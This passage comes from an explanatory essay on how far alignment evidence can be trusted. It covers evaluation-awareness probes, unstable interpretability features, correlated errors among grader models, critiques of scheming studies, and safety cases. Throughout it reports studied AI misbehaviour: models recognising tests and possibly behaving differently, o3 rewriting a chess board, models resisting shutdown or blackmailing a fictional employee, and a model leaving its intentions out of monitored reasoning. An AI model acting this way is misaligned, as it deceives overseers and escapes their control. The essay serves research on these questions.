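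*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared six models' activations on real conversations with users and on questions from standard tests. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, picked out the test question more than 70 per cent of the time in every model. Guessing would give 50 per cent. However, the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. A grader found no sign of it in at least 94 per cent of their answers.

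The correlation between the probe and the models' statements was below 0.19, so the two mostly disagreed. The correlation is low partly because few answers mention a test. If only 6 per cent do, it could not exceed about 0.4, even if the probe gave exactly those answers its highest scores. But the internal signal had some connection with the statements, because steering along the probe's direction made models talk more often about being tested.

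It is less clear whether the probe detects awareness. One of the tests consisted of mathematics problems, which differ from ordinary conversation in subject and style, so a probe could learn to recognise them without the model representing anything like "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined part of this problem by rewriting prompts. When researchers asked models directly whether a prompt came from a test, much of the models' success depended on the prompt's format, and 13 of 36 models failed after even a neutral rewording. The internal signal remained after the rewriting. Steering several layers at once in models with about 8 billion parameters also changed their results on other tasks and shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

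This is moderate evidence that something inside the models distinguishes tests from ordinary use and can affect what they do. It doesn't show that the models behave well only because they are being tested. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and the probe gives all 100 a high score. The model might be refusing because the requests are harmful, and it would then refuse them outside tests too. Researchers could check by suppressing the signal and repeating the requests. If refusals fell to 60, the original result would have been misleading. If they stayed at 98, the signal would be real but harmless, at least for those requests.

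### Do interpretability methods agree with each other?

All of this assumes that features and circuits reflect the model and not just the method that found them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders several times on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared across the different starts. They found similar instability in three models and several autoencoder designs, although an older design was more stable than the most advanced one.

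Some ambiguity is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained only to rebuild the activations can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose Paris and France are only ever mentioned together in the data. One feature for both would rebuild the activations as well as two, and nothing in the data could show which description was right.

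Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. More data may not solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features. Other researchers are trying to design more stable dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a method that Thomas Fel and colleagues developed for image models in 2025. Stability would be an improvement, but a stable method can still give the same wrong answer every time.

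Wang and colleagues showed that pushing GPT-4o's activations in the direction of the toxic persona feature makes the model misaligned. This remains true even if another dictionary divides the same region of activation space differently, perhaps into two features instead of one. Soligo's group also found a direction with a similar effect without using a dictionary. The name "toxic persona" is less secure than the effect, because it depends on how people interpret the texts that activate the feature.

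Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of problem with circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and trained them on simple logical tasks. One such task is to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Two different procedures do this:

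- Check that at least one switch is on, and that they are not both on.
- Check whether the first is on and the second off, or the second on and the first off.

Both procedures give the right answer in all four possible cases, so nobody can tell from the answers which one a network uses. Looking inside the network did not settle the matter either, because Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Even when they tested explanations by intervening in the network, more than one procedure passed.

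It is unclear how far this applies to large models, where nobody can list all the possible explanations. Large models have more components, which could make the problem worse, but their behaviour is also more varied, which could rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues refer to a proposal to check explanations against several complementary criteria. For some purposes, researchers don't need a unique explanation. An engineer who only wants to suppress misaligned answers can use Haseeb and Tahir's heads if replacing them works, even if another set would work as well. Uniqueness matters more when someone claims that a model is safe because a harmful mechanism is absent, since a second circuit could produce the same behaviour.

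### Where the evidence agrees

| Claim | Behavioural tests | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples can cause broad misalignment | Yes, in many models, but one of eight hardly changed | Internal changes accompany it and can appear before tests detect it | Nobody predicted the original finding; later forecasts beat chance |
| One direction inside a model controls it, whatever the training data | Models with the same overall rate often misbehave in different ways | Yes for several sets of bad advice, no for insecure code | The persona explanation allows a shared direction but does not require one |
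| It occurs because general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment | No clearly better-behaved alternative found among the learning schedules tried | The original model's activations help to predict where misalignment spreads | Rival explanations fit most of the same results |
| Auditors can find a hidden objective | Often, with the best tools, if the model learned the behaviour from documents; much less often if it learned from conversations | Helps with some models and misleads with others | Not tested; the answer is known because researchers planted it |
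| Models distinguish tests from ordinary use | They rarely mention it, and their answers depend heavily on format | Yes, though probes may partly detect subject or style | Expected if training rewards good behaviour only in tests |
| Good test results hide worse behaviour in ordinary use | Tests alone can't show this | Steering changes some results, but not enough to establish it | Possible, but training may also remove the fault |
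| The features in a dictionary are the model's real units | Tests have little bearing on this | No, only 30 per cent recurred in one large comparison | Features that always occur together can't be separated without further assumptions |

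## What agreement would show that an alignment claim is stable?

Behavioural tests and interpretability both support the claim that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Their agreement adds less support if the same error could affect both, and at present it could. Researchers often use graded answers to find directions inside a model, and other language models do much of the grading, so grading mistakes could distort both kinds of evidence. The model under study may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

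### Internal directions that come from behaviour

To find a "misaligned" direction, researchers usually start from answers that a grader has labelled as aligned or misaligned. If the grader wrongly labels blunt answers as misaligned, the researchers may find a direction for bluntness instead. Pushing a model along that direction will make its answers blunter, the same grader will label them as misaligned, and the two methods will seem to confirm each other.

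Selection can make this worse. Wang and colleagues tried 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. If 1,000 useless features each had a 1 per cent chance of seeming to work, about ten would. The strongest feature passed a further check, because subtracting it reduced misalignment in models the group had already fine-tuned.

Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the labels from somewhere other than the graded answers. They know which model they trained on wrong advice and which on correct advice. They can compare the two models' activations on the same neutral text to find a direction, and only then test whether that direction changes the graded answers. They can also repeat the search with shuffled labels to see how often it succeeds by chance.

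Internal measurements can add information, since the "toxic persona" feature responded to smaller amounts of wrong health advice than the behavioural test could detect. But a feature chosen without using that test might be less sensitive.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Using several language models as graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both chose a wrong answer, they chose the same one 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies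 and had different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models would choose a tempting wrong option, or a correct option that the answer key wrongly marks as false. Mistakes in the key would also make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models. Of the two, only tempting options are a problem for anyone who hopes that one grader will catch another's mistakes.

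Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the same chance for two equally accurate models whose mistakes are independent. If both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 would then make κ about 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

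Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, with a correlation between similarity and the judge's score of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. So choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem. The group also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

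A vote among models can fail for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show how often graders share mistakes about misalignment. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against correct answers. For misalignment, people would have to label a random sample. Suppose the sample shows that a grader flags 90 per cent of misaligned answers and 5 per cent of aligned ones. If it flags 12 per cent of a model's answers, the true rate is

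(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.2 per cent

This correction works if the grader's error rates are the same outside the sample. In the last section's two comparisons with human raters, one grader agreed with them closely and the other only moderately, so researchers can't assume that the correction will be small. They don't need a grader for behaviour that a program can check, such as an agent deleting a file.

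Language models also name the features that interpretability researchers find, and a wrong name can match a grader's wrong verdict. Researchers can test a name by showing people only the name and asking them to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

### A model that recognises a test

A model's ability to recognize tests could affect several methods at once. A model that behaves differently in tests probably also has different activations in them, so activations measured on test prompts may not reflect ordinary use either.

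Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that existing experiments show "evaluation awareness". Models can pick out transcripts of tests, but this doesn't show that they know when they are being tested, just as a network that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection to the name is fair, but it matters less for independence, because a model that responds differently to test-like prompts will mislead testers whether or not it knows anything about its situation.

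Researchers can suppress the internal signal and repeat the test, build tests out of ordinary conversations, or monitor real use. Steering experiments have changed how often harmful requests succeed, but nobody can tell whether the new rate was more accurate without knowing the true one. Monitoring real use has better support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. The tests may have missed them because they were too short, so the result supports monitoring but doesn't show that the model recognized the tests.

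### What the ape-language projects got wrong

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts to teach apes language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Another chimpanzee learned to use tokens, and a gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000 signs.

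By 1978 several projects, using two species and two kinds of symbol, seemed to agree that apes could use language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he called Nim Chimpsky. But his recordings of every session showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated requests for an orange. Nim may have learned only that more signing brought more food. The agreement between projects could not rule this out, because researchers who were attached to their animals had interpreted the signs without adequate controls.

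Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. Many rely on anecdotes, lack a control condition, don't define what would count as scheming, or describe results in language that assumes the models have intentions. One study of chess reported that models "hack" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, but the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may have been merely bad ones. In other experiments, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions about shutting down and reported that it sometimes resisted. Nobody would call a model dangerous for hesitating between two desserts after conflicting advice, though the behaviour would be much the same. The group also notes that a small, close-knit set of authors wrote most of these papers, which weakens their genetic independence.

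In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, several of the researchers replied. Sören Mindermann, who worked on a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said the criticisms don't apply to every paper, as the critics had written. His co-author Aengus Lynch said the team had deliberately closed off harmless options to show what a model might do. Mindermann also argued that quick, less rigorous exploration is still needed because AI changes so fast. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses in the research but still concludes that the behaviour is concerning.

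A demonstration like the blackmail study can establish that a model is capable of something, but not how often the model would do it unprompted, which Summerfield and colleagues call its propensity. Even ten demonstrations of capability that agreed would not establish its propensity. Harry Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, gives a practical reason to distinguish capability from propensity. He accepts that alarming demonstrations may attract money to the field, but argues that if they exaggerate how likely a threat is, researchers will neglect other threats.

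*SchemeArena* (2026) measures capability and propensity separately by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. GPT-4o simulated the software tools in every scenario, so a flaw in its simulations could affect all the results.

Tests in other areas of AI have similar problems. Mayne and others reviewed 445 tests and found, according to Transformer, that papers often fail to define what they measure and claim more than their evidence supports. Two tests with "honesty" in their titles may measure different traits, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about with questionnaires.

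### Safety cases

Engineers in some industries have to make a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. As in Wimsatt's chain of steps, a small chance of error in each claim can leave the whole argument doubtful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and says high confidence will probably be very hard to reach. It suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help.

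In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood trace this idea to software engineering, where separate teams may write different versions of a program so that one can work when another fails. Two arguments for the same claim likewise lose this benefit if one mistaken assumption would ruin both.

Adding a second argument for a claim can even reduce confidence in it. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled a safety system with one line of evidence from testing and another from verification, which checks a program against its specification. In one plausible example, the second line reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its earlier level. But they found other cases in which a second line that entirely supported the claim left less confidence than the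 first had given alone.

This can happen when two good results together cast doubt on an assumption behind both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model behaves well in ordinary use, and gives it two very demanding tests. A well-behaved model has a 30 per cent chance of a perfect score on each test, and a badly behaved one has a 10 per cent chance. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the model recognises both tests and gets perfect scores whatever it does elsewhere.

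| Result | Chance if the model behaves well | Chance if it does not | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on the first test | 0.370 | 0.190 | 66% |
| Perfect scores on both tests | 0.181 | 0.109 | 62% |
| Perfect scores, if the model could not recognise the second test | 0.111 | 0.019 | 85% |

A model that doesn't recognise the tests is so unlikely to get two perfect scores that recognition becomes the more probable explanation. Claveau and Grenier found the same pattern with instruments that can be stuck on positive. Littlewood and Wright claimed only that nobody should assume a second supporting argument always helps, not that this pattern is common in real safety assessments.

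In September 2026 OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It also proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests, set limits that would block further progress, and hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. Hiding the reasoning helps to keep it as independent evidence about the model's behaviour, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks innocent may learn to write such reasoning.

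OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and layers of protection such as monitoring and isolated computers. These layers limit the damage if a claim about the model is false, but they don't make the claim more probable. Later that month OpenAI proposed that all developers agree on thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before crossing them. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help decide when developers should provide more evidence, but it can't show whether that evidence is good enough.

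### Scoring emergent misalignment

None of these standards sets a threshold for how much agreement is enough, but the features Coko identifies in the Avogadro case can at least serve as a checklist. The table applies them to the claim that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples causes broad misalignment in language models. The scores are judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

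| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The methods agree on a number | No | Behavioural tests give rates and interpretability gives directions, with no common quantity |
| The values are close | No | Average scores in one study ran from 0.565 to 0.001 |
| There are many determinations | Partly | Many experiments, but few kinds of method |
| They rest on different assumptions | Partly | Activations differ from answers, but graded answers often help to choose the directions |
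| They are genetically independent | No | Later groups knew the first result, and most reused its questions |
| The phenomena are unrelated | Partly | Insecure code, bad advice and rewards for wrong answers differ, but all are ways of training language models |
| Some determinations are of high quality | Yes | The main studies compared bad training examples with good ones |
| No discordant results remain | No | One model hardly changed, and the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated in another |
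| New experiments answered the discordant results | Partly | Matching answer lengths explained one apparent cure, but nobody has confirmed why the resistant model resisted |

The low score matters for broader claims about how large the effect is, which models have it and why, but it doesn't make the basic effect doubtful. Betley's group compared insecure with secure code, and that comparison is good evidence of a cause even without interpretability. Summerfield and colleagues single out the group's paper for testing carefully how far the effect generalises, and note that the group registered parts of its analysis in advance.

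In *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, Coko calls a result robust if it stays the same when the experimental conditions change, and multiply determined if separate procedures agree on it. Emergent misalignment is fairly robust, since it has appeared with many datasets and models, but it has much less support from separate procedures.

### One model or a class of models

Anyone who keeps a copy of a model can retest a claim about it in ten years because its weights are fixed, although instructions and tools will also affect what the model does. A claim about language models in general also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

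More prompts strengthen only the first kind of claim. Asking GPT-4o ten thousand questions still tests only one language model. In the study of eight models, one hardly changed. Even if the other seven all showed the effect and the eight were a random sample, the share of all models with the effect could be anywhere from 47 to almost 100 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because developers train their models on similar text, so the models are not independent cases. Perrin could generalise from one flask of argon because other argon behaves the same way, but developers keep changing how they build language models.

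### An agreement rule for emergent misalignment

Alignment researchers could decide what would count as agreement before they see the results, as the kilogram committee did. The rule below is an illustration with invented thresholds. It tests the claim that fine-tuning an open model on wrong advice in one subject raises its rate of misbehaviour in other subjects by at least 10 percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on correct advice.

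1. Three teams that do not share results write their own training data, with wrong and correct answers of equal length. They test the same ten models, drawn by lot from a published list and built by at least five developers.
2. In at least eight of the models, all three teams find the rise. People check a random sample of the answers, and the teams correct the graders' rates.
3. A fourth team, which sees no graded answers, finds a direction in each model from the training data alone. In at least eight models, removing it halves the rise, and removing random directions does not.
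4. Before the fine-tuning, theorists publish a predicted rise for each model. At least eight predictions fall within 10 points of the result.
5. Suppressing the signal of a test, or using prompts from ordinary conversations, changes the average rise by less than 5 points.
6. Nobody drops a model that fails. The teams may narrow the claim to exclude a type of model, but they must then test the narrower claim on ten new models.

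If only half of all models had the effect, at least eight of ten tested models would show it about 5 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent had it, at least eight would show it 93 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the models are independent, which is why the rule requires models from several developers.

Existing evidence would not meet all of these conditions. The fourth is probably the hardest to meet, because forecasts of misalignment are better than chance but no theory yet reliably predicts the size of the effect. The sixth prevents researchers from explaining away each failure afterward.

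### Could researchers meet such a rule?

Alignment researchers have some advantages over Perrin. He couldn't remove the molecules from water to see whether his grains stopped moving, but they can remove a direction from a model and ask the same question again. They can also copy a model exactly, train it again with one change, or plant a fault so they know the right answer. Most of the links between their methods come from choices they could make differently, such as which labels to use and who checks the grader.

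The main difficulty is that training can change a model in response to the methods used to study it, whereas Rutherford's counting did not change how many alpha particles radium emitted. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers monitored a model's written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the model seemed to learn to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. If developers train against every fault that a method detects, the method may stop detecting faults that are still there, and several methods could fail together in this way.

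Models are also replaced quickly, so a group that took a year to meet the rule above might finish with evidence about models that few people still used. That evidence would be enough for claims about those ten models. To support a claim about later models, the group would have to publish its predictions before developers released those models, then repeat the tests on them.
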